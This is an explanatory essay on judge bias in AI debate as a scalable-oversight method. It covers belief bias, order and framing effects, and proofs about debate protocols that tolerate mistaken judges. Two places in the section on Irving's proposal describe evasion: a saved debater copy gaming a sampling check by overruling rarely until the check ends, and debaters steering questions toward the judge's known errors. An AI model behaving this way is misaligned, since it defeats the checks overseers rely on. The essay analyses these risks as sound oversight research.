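*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, compares how much people's ratings of political arguments depend on the arguments and on what people already believe. Hedrih (2025) describes its three experiments in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. In the first, people said how true they thought eight claims were, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and then rated an argument about each one. Good arguments gave strong evidence, while bad ones had flaws such as restating the claim or appealing to its popularity. People rated good arguments higher, but whether an argument fitted their beliefs affected their ratings about three times as much as whether it was good. The result was the same in the second experiment,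 where half the participants rated the arguments before stating any beliefs.

In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans to rate 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. An argument's rating differed by about 1.95 points between the two ends of the belief scale. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than those that contradicted themselves halfway through, and 1.45 points higher than those that relied on a famous person's opinion. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested 112 people and found a difference of 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 points between good and contradictory arguments. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne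 and colleagues (2026) reported a similar effect of belief among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

The comparison depends on how bad the bad arguments are and on comparing people with opposite extreme beliefs, and there may be few judges that extreme. In the 2024 experiment, belief raised or lowered the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, so the figures can be combined. If neutral judges rate arguments for and against the claims alike, a judge at the end of the scale would rate an appeal to authority for their own side about half a point above a good argument for the other side. A judge one step from neutral would rate the good argument about 0.8 points above the appeal to authority. Argument quality therefore affected everyone's ratings, but not enough to outweigh the beliefs of the most committed judges.

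It can also be reasonable to let beliefs affect a rating, because someone with good reason to think a conclusion is false also has reason to suspect that the evidence for it is incomplete. This defence works less well for Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment, where the contradictory arguments for the left-wing and right-wing conclusions on each topic used essentially the same sentences in a different order. Both left-leaning and right-leaning people still preferred the version that matched their politics.

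Each person read only one argument on each topic, with no reply from an opponent who could have pointed out that half of the evidence supported the other side. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of persuasion, since someone can give an argument a low rating and still change their mind because of it. The experiments therefore show that judges' beliefs can give one debater an advantage, but not how much of that advantage a good reply would remove.

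### Errors that discussion removes

Some reasoning errors are very common among people working alone but become much rarer once people argue with each other. A well-known example comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

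Only 10% to 20% of people solve the standard version of the Wason selection task alone. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) describes an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998) in which 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. If each person had a 15% chance of knowing the answer, 56% of groups of five would include at least one person who knew it. So even if that person always convinced the others, some groups must have worked the answer out together. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues) reports that most people, including specialists, don't expect discussion to help this much.

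Groups might also follow whoever sounds most certain. Trouche and colleagues tested this with other puzzles, including this one. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

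In an online experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer and then read a short argument for the right one. Sixty-five changed their minds, and 62 of them could explain why. None of the 19 people who began with the right answer gave it up after reading an argument for the wrong one. People who were more confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to abandon it.

Two follow-up tests came closer to a debate by showing people an argument for each answer. In the first, 21 of the 50 people who had started with the usual wrong answer switched to the right one. The second kept the same two arguments but changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which made "impossible to tell" correct. The argument that had persuaded people in the first test was now invalid, and it persuaded only 1 of the 26 people who had the right answer. People were therefore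 responding to whether the argument was sound, since its wording was the same in both tests.

Face-to-face discussion worked better than a single written argument. Among 87 students, 22% solved the puzzle alone and 63% after discussing it in small groups. All 11 groups in which someone had already found the answer adopted it, even when that person wasn't the most confident member. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) repeated this with 226 students in much larger groups. The right answer spread when students could discuss the problem, but little or not at all when they could only see each other's answers.

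Members of these groups share an incentive, unlike the two sides of a debate. The entry *Reasoning and Argumentation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that discussion works best when people disagree but have a common incentive. A student who sees that they are wrong has no reason to keep arguing, but a dishonest debater does, and can prepare a more misleading argument than someone who has made a mistake.

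### What makes an answer demonstrable

Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) described when a single person with the right answer can be expected to convince a group. The answer must be demonstrably correct within a verbal or mathematical system. The person who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others need to know enough to recognise a correct solution. Debate is designed to supply a capable and motivated demonstrator, and its protocol sets the time, but debate does not ensure that the judge can recognise the solution or that the question has a demonstrable answer.

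When a condition fails, discussion can make things worse. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment in which children discussed a physics problem that required distinguishing ordinary speed from speed of rotation. The children didn't understand this distinction, and their answers got worse. A confident person who is wrong can also prevail when the problem is easy. In another experiment they cite, pairs worked on simple mathematics, and 7 of the 12 pairs in which the more confident person was wrong adopted the wrong answer.

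Trouche and colleagues found that groups of ten-year-olds sometimes failed to reach the right answer to a puzzle even when a member already had it. In one puzzle, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He gains €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than he sold it for seems to cancel his first profit. When a member already had the right answer to this puzzle, the group reached it in only 8 of 13 cases, and it often went with the most confident child. On two other puzzles, groups reached the right answer in 14 of 15 such cases.

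The children who had the right answer could show the arithmetic, but they may have lacked an explanation of why the tempting answer is wrong. In earlier research that Trouche and colleagues cite, 46% of university students gave the tempting answer when the collector traded one object twice, but only 12% did when he traded two different objects. So a good rebuttal might be to ask, "What if the second stamp were a different one?" The prices and the profit would be the same, but the supposed loss would no longer seem to exist.

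The mistake survived the arguments some groups had, but it probably wouldn't survive the best one. This also suggests that an honest debater should prepare both a proof of the right answer and an explanation of why the wrong one looks right.

### Choices that people keep after hearing both sides

Sometimes people understand the argument against their answer and keep the answer anyway. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a case of this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). The axiom comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and the best-known challenge to it from the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets and these prizes:

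| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, the certain million, over B. Many of the same people choose D over C, since the chance of winning is nearly the same and the prize is much larger. Savage's axiom rules out this pair of choices. A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

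Slovic and Tversky had people read arguments for and against the axiom, and they still kept choices that violated it. It isn't clear that these choices are errors, but if they are, they are good candidates for errors that survive rebuttal.

One way to argue that these preferences are mistaken is to imagine that the person learns more before the draw. Suppose Maya prefers A to B because she likes certainty, and also prefers D to C. She holds D and learns that her ticket is between 1 and 11. She now faces the same choice between a sure million and a gamble on five million that she earlier made in favor of certainty, so she would pay a small fee to exchange D for C. If her ticket is above 11, C and D are both worthless. Maya therefore chose D knowing she would pay to undo that choice in the only case where it matters. Savage himself at first made the choices that break the axiom, then studied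 a table like this one and decided he had made a mistake.

A defender of the choices can reply that the table leaves out disappointment. Drawing ticket 1 feels worse after turning down a certain million than after turning down a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. If this feeling counts as part of the outcome, "nothing" under B is worse than "nothing" under D, and the choices no longer break the axiom. But this reply could excuse almost any inconsistent choice, so the defender also has to say which feelings count. Maya could also avoid the fee by deciding in advance to stick with D.

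If people who hear arguments for both answers to a problem tend to move towards one of them, that is some evidence that the arguments for it are better, but it cannot by itself establish that the answer is right. Trouche and colleagues report that Stanovich and West (1999) gave people a series of decision and reasoning problems, then an argument for each answer. On most of the problems, more people moved to the answer that the researchers considered correct than away from it. But on problems about base rates (how common something is in general), the argument for the standard answer was no more convincing than the other one. Trouche and colleagues point out that experts had long argued about those problems too. The series also included Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes that a predictor has filled, and philosophers still disagree about which answer is correct.

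Testing whether an error survives rebuttal requires a known correct answer. Before calling Maya's choices an error, someone would have to decide whether the axiom is binding, and the people who keep breaking it dispute that it is.

### When a rebuttal is likely to work

An error is least likely to survive when the rebuttal ends in a step the judge can check and everyone agrees what the check would show. In the married couple puzzle, the judge only has to consider two possibilities for Linda, married or unmarried, and almost everyone accepts that one of them must be true. One group of students disputed this, arguing that widowers might not fit either category, and it was the only group to reject a right answer that one of its members had found. The judge also needs the relevant concepts, which the children with the physics problem lacked, and may need to hear why the wrong answer is tempting.

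In the detective debates, judges could check whether an argument fitted the reported facts, but had to estimate for themselves how strongly a motive or an opportunity pointed to a suspect. A misleading style can more easily distort these estimates. With the political claims, people can also disagree about standards, since two people can accept the same facts about abortion but differ over how much each fact matters. In the lottery, the arithmetic is easy to check, and people disagree only about the standard.

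This pattern comes from comparing experiments that used different people, tasks and arguments, so it is a prediction and not an established result. Nobody seems to have varied these features one at a time, with debaters who could respond to each other. A direct test could give the same judges two versions of a question, only one of which lets the honest debater end on something the judges can look up.

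Many important questions involve disagreements about both facts and values. Whether a city should close a street to cars depends partly on how much traffic would move to neighbouring streets, and a debater can cite counts from a trial closure that the judge can look up. It also depends on how to weigh a shopkeeper's lost sales against cleaner air. If the judge is wrong about the traffic, a good rebuttal should correct the mistake. But Bob can then move the debate to the trade-off between sales and air quality, where the judge's existing preferences have more influence and Alice has no comparable evidence for the judge to check.

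## Effects of speaking order and wording

A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A debater may win because she spoke first, or because the question described a policy by the lives it saves instead of the deaths it allows. An experimenter can vary the speaking order and the wording without changing the facts, so varying them is a fairly direct test of whether a judge responds to content.

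### Why order shouldn't matter

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, so the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. If a judge starts at 0.5 on whether a town's water is unsafe, then hears about a positive test (likelihood ratio 20) and a clean inspection of the pipes (likelihood ratio 1/5), the judge should end at 0.8 in either order.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second |
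|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then inspection | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Inspection, then test | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Changing the order in which a judge hears two items of evidence can make their beliefs halfway through very different, but the final belief is the same. This also holds when the items are related, as long as the judge assesses how probable each item is in light of what they have already heard. So if reordering the same speeches changes the verdict, the judge isn't weighing content alone.

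A clean test of speaking order has to keep the speeches the same and randomize which comes first. In a real debate the second speaker replies to the first, so reversing the order changes what both of them say. It also changes what the judge can infer when a speaker ignores an argument. If Bob ignores an argument Alice has just made, the judge can reasonably suspect that he has no answer to it, but not if he spoke before she made it.

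People also often answer a question differently after answering another one. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, model this with mathematics from quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In their model, drawing one conclusion changes a person's state of mind before the next question. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) shows that a Bayesian model can produce such effects too, if the person already believes that the two questions are correlated. Asking judges for their opinion halfway through a debate, which Irving and colleagues recommend as a check, might therefore affect the final verdict.

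### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known account of how people depart from order-invariance is the belief-adjustment model of Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (*Order Effects in Belief Updating*, 1992). A person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and hears an item of evidence whose strength is also between 0 and 1. In the simplest version:

- after a positive item, new belief = old belief + (1 − old belief) × strength
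- after a negative item, new belief = old belief − old belief × strength

The full model adds two numbers for the person's sensitivity to positive and negative evidence, both set to 1 here. The higher a belief already is, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect.

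Suppose a judge starts with a belief of 0.5 in a claim and hears one supporting and one opposing argument, each of strength 0.6. If the supporting argument comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the opposing argument comes first, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The judge ends up favoring the side that spoke second, even though the arguments are equally strong. Psychologists call this a recency effect, and an advantage for the first speaker a primacy effect.

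The final beliefs under the two orders differ by the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the starting belief. Order therefore matters most when both sides have strong arguments. This is unfortunate for debate, where training is supposed to strengthen both sides' arguments. Two arguments on the same side produce no order effect, because each closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 0 or 1.

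Speaking second can also let a weaker argument win. If Alice's argument has strength 0.6 and Bob replies with one of strength 0.4, the belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.48, and Bob narrowly wins. Longer debates don't remove the advantage of speaking last. If both sides keep using arguments of strength 0.6, the belief settles into alternating between about 0.29 after Bob's turns and 0.71 after Alice's. At strength 1 it alternates between 0 and 1, as it does for the judge described earlier who always sides with the last speaker.

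Experiments support the main predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when the evidence was mixed, and larger ones when the items differed more in value. The effects remained significant after training meant to help people understand the task. This suggests that it might not be enough for Alice to warn the judge against overrating whatever Bob says last.

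Recency can also have a simpler cause, which is that people give too little weight to what they believed before each new item, as in the model used in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*. Suppose a judge shrinks their existing log-odds by a fifth whenever they hear something new. Starting from even odds, an item with a likelihood ratio of 4 followed by one of 1/4 leaves them at a probability of 0.43, and the reverse order leaves them at 0.57. A judge who overreacts or underreacts to every item equally, but keeps the full weight of their earlier belief, shows no order effect. A judge can therefore pass a test for order effects while badly misjudging how strong the evidence is.

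*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* attributes a further variant to McKenzie and colleagues, in which the judge compares each argument with a minimum acceptable strength. A point in Alice's favour that falls below this minimum counts against her. If the minimum is 0.3, a true point of strength 0.2 lowers the judge's belief in her answer, so she would do better to leave it out.

### Detective debates and the first speaker

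Liu and colleagues found that judges' accuracy in their detective debates differed greatly with speaking order, in the opposite direction to the worked example. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without a deliberately misleading style, which only 72 people judged, the figures were 75% and 32%. Among those judges, 71% chose the side that spoke first.

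Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people hear a short, simple series and judge only at the end, because the first item becomes the starting point and everything after it counts as a single adjustment. For complex material, they expected recency. It is hard to say in advance which description fits six speeches about a missing briefcase, so this result neither confirms nor refutes their model.

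This may not be an order effect, because there were only four stories, each with one fixed speaking order. For each story, the table shows how often the judges who explained their verdict were right, and how many of six AI models judged the plain debate correctly.

| Story | The culprit's accuser spoke | People who were right | AI models that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% | 3 of 6 |
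| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

The last two stories had the same speaking order but still differed by 22 points, about as much as the two orders differed overall. If order had no effect and the stories varied in difficulty, assigning orders at random would put the accuser first in the two easiest stories one time in six. Liu and colleagues point out that they balanced the order, with the accuser first in two stories and second in two. This prevents a preference for one position from helping the true side across the whole experiment, but it doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of the stories, and neither would recruiting more judges for the same four stories.

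Some indirect evidence suggests that order did matter. Readers of the website where the stories first appeared voted on who was guilty, and by the size of these votes each pair contains one easy story and one hard one. Six AI models also read the same four plain debates as the people did, and they chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. If the first speakers had better material, one might expect the models to favour them too. But the judges read only the debates, not the original stories, and 24 verdicts from six models are too few to settle much.

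The researchers could run a better test with little extra work by printing each debate in both orders, swapping the two speeches within each round, and giving each version to half of the judges. The speeches can be swapped because the system wrote the rebuttals from a fixed summary of the opponent's claims, not from the opponent's exact words.

### An AI judge and the second speaker

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, reported the opposite preference in an AI judge. Four models debated 145 questions without agreed answers, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Many of the questions were moral, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each of the six possible pairs of models held 290 debates in which the second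 debater could read the first one's latest speech before replying. In five of the six pairs, the second debater won significantly more than half of the debates. The exception was the pair of OpenAI's o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Each model opened half of its debates, so differences in skill don't explain the result. But the first debater also chose which side to defend. Before choosing, it read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with its own views. If a model put duty above revenge, for instance, they might describe the judge as vindictive. Models often switched sides to suit this description. The actual judge never saw it and was told to be objective.

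First debaters therefore often defended the answer they thought an imagined judge would prefer. This probably lost them many debates, because the actual judge had firm preferences. On average, it chose the same answer in about 86% of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing. Some or all of the second speaker's advantage may have come from being assigned the answer the judge preferred.

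Taken at face value, the two experiments suggest that people favour the first speaker and an AI judge favours the second. Neither isolates the effect of order, and they differ in subject and format, so it would be premature to correct human verdicts by a fixed amount in either direction. A designer who doesn't know which way a judge leans can still arrange the debate so that the lean helps both debaters equally, as several of the remedies below do.

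### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in someone's choice caused by describing the same options in different words. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read the same outcomes described as deaths.

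| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups had the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people tend to avoid risk when an outcome looks like a gain and to accept it when the outcome looks like a loss.

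Some researchers dispute that readers take the two descriptions to mean the same thing. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), David Mandel found that most people understood "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, where at least 400 die. The effect vanished when the wording specified exact numbers. However, Chick, Reyna and Corbin still found framing effects after removing the ambiguity (*Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, 2016). If Mandel is right, an opponent can correct much of the effect by stating both numbers.

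### When the opponent supplies the other wording

Each group in the disease experiment saw only one description. In a debate, Alice can say that her programme saves 200 people for certain, and Bob can answer that it leaves 400 to die. Under best play, he would do so whenever it helps him.

James Druckman tested something close to this in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). Some participants read a problem in one wording and then in the opposite wording, and others discussed it with people who had read a different version. The framing effects shrank and often disappeared. The original 50-point difference is mostly not a surviving error by the previous section's standard, because a short, obvious reply removes it.

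The effect of wording is harder to counter when the two descriptions emphasise different considerations instead of restating the same numbers. A rally by a hate group can be described as a question of free speech or of public safety, and both concerns are real. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that people who heard both sides' framing of an issue tended to choose the position that fitted their own values. Hearing both sides made them less dependent on either side's wording, but two judges with different values could still hear a perfectly balanced debate about the rally and reach opposite verdicts.

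One framing may also be more persuasive than the other. Dennis Chong and Druckman found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that a strong frame tended to beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often, while frames of similar strength roughly cancelled out. They measured strength by how persuasive other people found each frame. So competition protects a judge from a one-sided description, but a misleading description still has an advantage if it is more persuasive.

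The time between arguments also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks, and most people gave more weight to the latest one. People who had evaluated the first message carefully while reading it held on to their opinion more firmly. Judges of a debate usually read both sides in one sitting, which should weaken this effect, but judges who heard a case over several weeks would not have this advantage.

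### What the remedies restore

When the debaters speak simultaneously, neither gets an extra chance to reply, though both final speeches go unanswered. The judge still has to read one of them first, so this format doesn't remove the judge's own preference for whichever speech comes first or second.

Swapping the order of the speeches controls for that preference. In their simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues showed the judge each round's speeches in both orders, which is possible because the speeches don't respond to each other. In a sequential debate, a swap would put replies before the arguments they answer, so the researchers reran those debates with the other model opening. Each model then spoke in both positions, but the reruns produced new speeches, so a different verdict might be due to what the debaters said rather than the order.

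In the belief-adjustment example, if the judge starts at 0.5, averaging their final beliefs from the two orders gives exactly 0.5 plus half the difference between the strengths of Alice's and Bob's arguments. The table shows the judge's final belief in Alice's answer, which is the correct one.

| Strength the judge gives Alice / Bob | Alice first | Bob first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
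| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

In the middle row, the verdict depends on who speaks last, and averaging the two orders lets the better argument win. In the bottom row, Alice's argument deserves more than 0.3, but the judge finds it dull or technical and underrates it. Both orders and their average favour Bob, so the verdict is stable but wrong, even though the procedure treats the debaters equally. Agreement between the two orders therefore shows only that speaking order didn't decide the verdict.

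The detective debates show the same thing with real judges. Even if speaking order caused the whole difference between 63% and 41%, it would help the true side in half of the debates and hurt it in the other half. Across all 369 judges, about 52% were right, barely better than chance. Balancing the order removes the unfairness, but accuracy would rise only if the judges assessed the evidence better.

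Averaging the verdicts from both speaking orders can also remove the training signal. If a judge always sides with the first speaker, each debater wins once in every swapped pair, whatever either of them says, so training gives them no reason to be honest or to lie. Each debate also needs two judges, because a person who has read it in one order will remember it when reading it in the other. A difference between the two verdicts might then reflect a difference between the judges. Assigning judges at random balances this out over many debates, but any single pair of verdicts is still hard to interpret.

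### Questions without a neutral wording

Averaging can cover both speaking orders in a two-sided debate, but it can't cover every possible wording of a question. One could give judges several versions and average the results, but the average would depend on which versions were included. If three versions mentioned deaths and one mentioned lives saved, the average would favour the risky programme.

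Stating both numbers ("200 will live and 400 will die") is probably close to neutral for the disease problem, although one number still comes first. Other descriptions depend on a comparison that the wording leaves unstated. Suppose a company that employs 600 people announces a plan to keep 400 of them. The plan saves 400 jobs if the company would otherwise close, and destroys 200 if it would otherwise carry on. The debaters can argue about what would happen without the plan, and a judge who learns the answer has a good reason to prefer one description.

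Facts don't always settle which wording is neutral. Whether a tax cut gives people something or merely stops taking it from them depends on what they were entitled to, and the debaters may disagree about that. A wording that one judge finds neutral will then seem to another to assume the conclusion. Using a vaguer phrase, such as "changes the amount people pay", doesn't necessarily help, because judges may fill in the comparison themselves.

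Each debater could write a version of the question, and the judge could see both. This extends Druckman's competing descriptions to the question itself, and nobody has to find a neutral wording. One could also test the effect of wording by showing some judges only Alice's version and others only Bob's. If their verdicts differ, the verdict is well defined for each wording but not for the question both were meant to express. Giving both versions equal space treats the debaters equally, even if one version is misleading. Bob might ask whether the water "contains only minerals found in nature". Lead is found in nature, so Alice would have to spend part of her time explaining why that is the wrong question.

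## Debate rules that tolerate a systematically mistaken judge

Balancing the speaking order or the wording doesn't help when the judge is wrong about the substance of the debate. Even if no reply can correct the judge, the rules might still work around the mistake. Attempts to design such rules come from the mathematical theory of debate, where the judge answers small questions instead of weighing whole speeches.

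### A computation that consults people

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Most of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgement. In the model, the plan is a computation, M, and human judgement is again an oracle, H, that answers yes-or-no questions from M. The model leaves out how people arrive at their answers.

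Running M in full might take thousands of human judgements. In a debate, Alice runs M by predicting people's answers, and people answer only a question on which Bob disputes her prediction. If H always gives the same answer to the same question, a fixed number of human answers is enough, however long the computation is.

Like other theorems in this kind of model, the theorem guarantees only the result M would produce if it consulted people at every step. If people would overlook a flaw in a study, Alice does best to predict that they will overlook it.

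### Why asking again removes only some errors

Suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of everyone else. One person is wrong 20% of the time, but the majority of 11 people is wrong only about 1% of the time. If 80% of people instead make the same mistake on a question, the majority of 11 is wrong about 99% of the time, and asking more people only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

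*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) mentions nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light waves travel through a medium, the aether. Polling a hundred of them would have produced much the same wrong answer as polling ten. M can avoid such a mistake only by asking a different question, such as what an experiment should show if the aether exists.

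### Answers that are slightly off

Because people often disagree, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also consider an H that answers at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. Tiny errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation, so they require M to be stable. M is K-Lipschitz at H if, for any other oracle H′,

change in M's probability of answering "yes" < K × largest difference between H and H′ on any one question

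For example, suppose M sends the judge 1,000 questions. H always answers "yes", and H′ answers "yes" to each with probability 0.999. If M picks one question at random and outputs the judge's answer, replacing H with H′ lowers the probability that M outputs "yes" by 0.001, so K is about 1. If M outputs "yes" only when all 1,000 answers are "yes", that probability falls from 1 to about 0.37, so K must be more than 600.

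In the debate for this case, Alice states a probability for every step, and a random draw that neither debater controls picks the answer. Suppose she says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study. If Bob disputes this, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure. The number of human answers grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, since even with K = 1 they require about 20 million human answers at the disputed step.

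The Lipschitz condition guarantees that errors do little harm when they are small on every question. If K is 5 and people's probabilities are never off by more than 0.01, M's result shifts by less than 0.05. But if people are 90% likely to approve a study they should reject, they are off by 0.9 on that question, and the condition only limits the shift in M's result to less than 4.5. That limit is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when H is simply wrong on some limited set of questions.

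### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to do this. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. (If the designers know where people go wrong, they can deal with those questions in other ways.) The debate then gets an extra rule:

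1. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it.
2. Bob picks a set of questions on which he will overrule the judge. It can contain at most a fraction ε of the distribution.
3. When the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob supplies whatever answer he likes.
4. On all other questions, the judge's answer stands.

Suppose the distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely questions about caffeine research, and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. Alice claims that most of 99 studies are sound and show a benefit, so she needs 50 that meet both conditions.

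| Studies that really support her | Studies the judge accepts | Left after Bob overrules ten | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 56 | 46 | Alice loses, and her claim is false |
| 56 | 56 | 46 | Alice loses, although her claim is true |
| 66 | 66 | 56 | Alice wins, and her claim is true |

In the first row, the judge wrongly accepts eight studies, and Alice would have won without the extra rule. A false claim can't win under the rule if the assumption about H holds, because the judge is then wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions, and Bob may choose exactly those and give the right answers to them. The debate continues as if the judge had made no mistakes, and Alice loses.

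As the second row shows, Bob can also replace correct answers with false ones, so a true claim loses if the evidence favours it by too small a margin. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when her argument would survive any set of errors of the permitted size. Her claim may therefore be true even if she loses. One could hold a second debate under the same rule, with somebody defending the opposite claim, and treat the question as unresolved if that defender loses too. Both defenders would lose in each of the first two rows.

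### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob can't write out his set of questions in practice, because he would need an entry for every question anyone might ask. Irving instead suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters know the topic. To find out whether a question is in Bob's set, the system asks Cliff whether to overrule the judge on it. The system then resets Cliff to the saved state, so that Cliff doesn't remember earlier questions.

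The system also has to check that Cliff doesn't overrule too much, which it can do by sampling questions from the distribution and counting how many Cliff overrules. With ε at 0.1%, Cliff should overrule at most about 10 of 10,000 sampled questions, so a count of 100 would show that Bob had broken the rule. Resetting Cliff matters here because if Cliff could remember the check, it might overrule rarely until the check was over and then overrule everything in the debate.

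Cliff needs a good plan before the debate begins, which may be very hard. It would be easier to work out the plan as the debate narrows, giving each branch of the argument a share of the allowance. But different branches can depend on the same question, so Irving doesn't see how to divide the allowance. He is also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob can then use only sets he can describe efficiently. That may be enough for a mistake with a simple pattern, such as trusting any study with a large sample, but not for mistakes that follow no pattern.

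### When debaters choose the questions

The hardest part of the proposal is deciding which questions the fraction ε refers to. Suppose there are a million ordinary questions, all equally likely, and people misjudge 0.1% of them, or 1,000. If a debate used 20 questions picked at random, the judge would have about a 2% chance of misjudging at least one. But the debaters choose the questions, and all 20 could come from the 1,000 that people misjudge. The judge would then be wrong about every question in the debate, despite being right about 99.9% of ordinary questions.

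Irving distinguishes the natural distribution (questions people ordinarily face) from the induced distribution (questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge). Both cause trouble in this example:

- **Natural distribution.** Bob may overrule any 1,000 of the million questions, which easily covers all 20 in the debate. He can correct every mistake, so false claims lose. But he can also overrule 20 correct answers, so true claims lose too.
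- **Induced distribution.** In 1,000 debates, the judge answers 20,000 questions, and Bob may overrule 20 of them, or one for every 50 debates. Alice can win again. But the guarantee now requires people to be right about 99.9% of the questions that debaters pick, and if debaters steer towards the judge's mistakes, this is false.

We can learn the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but we may not know the natural one. In either case, we are still assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Evidence that people rarely go wrong on ordinary questions doesn't establish this for the questions in a debate.

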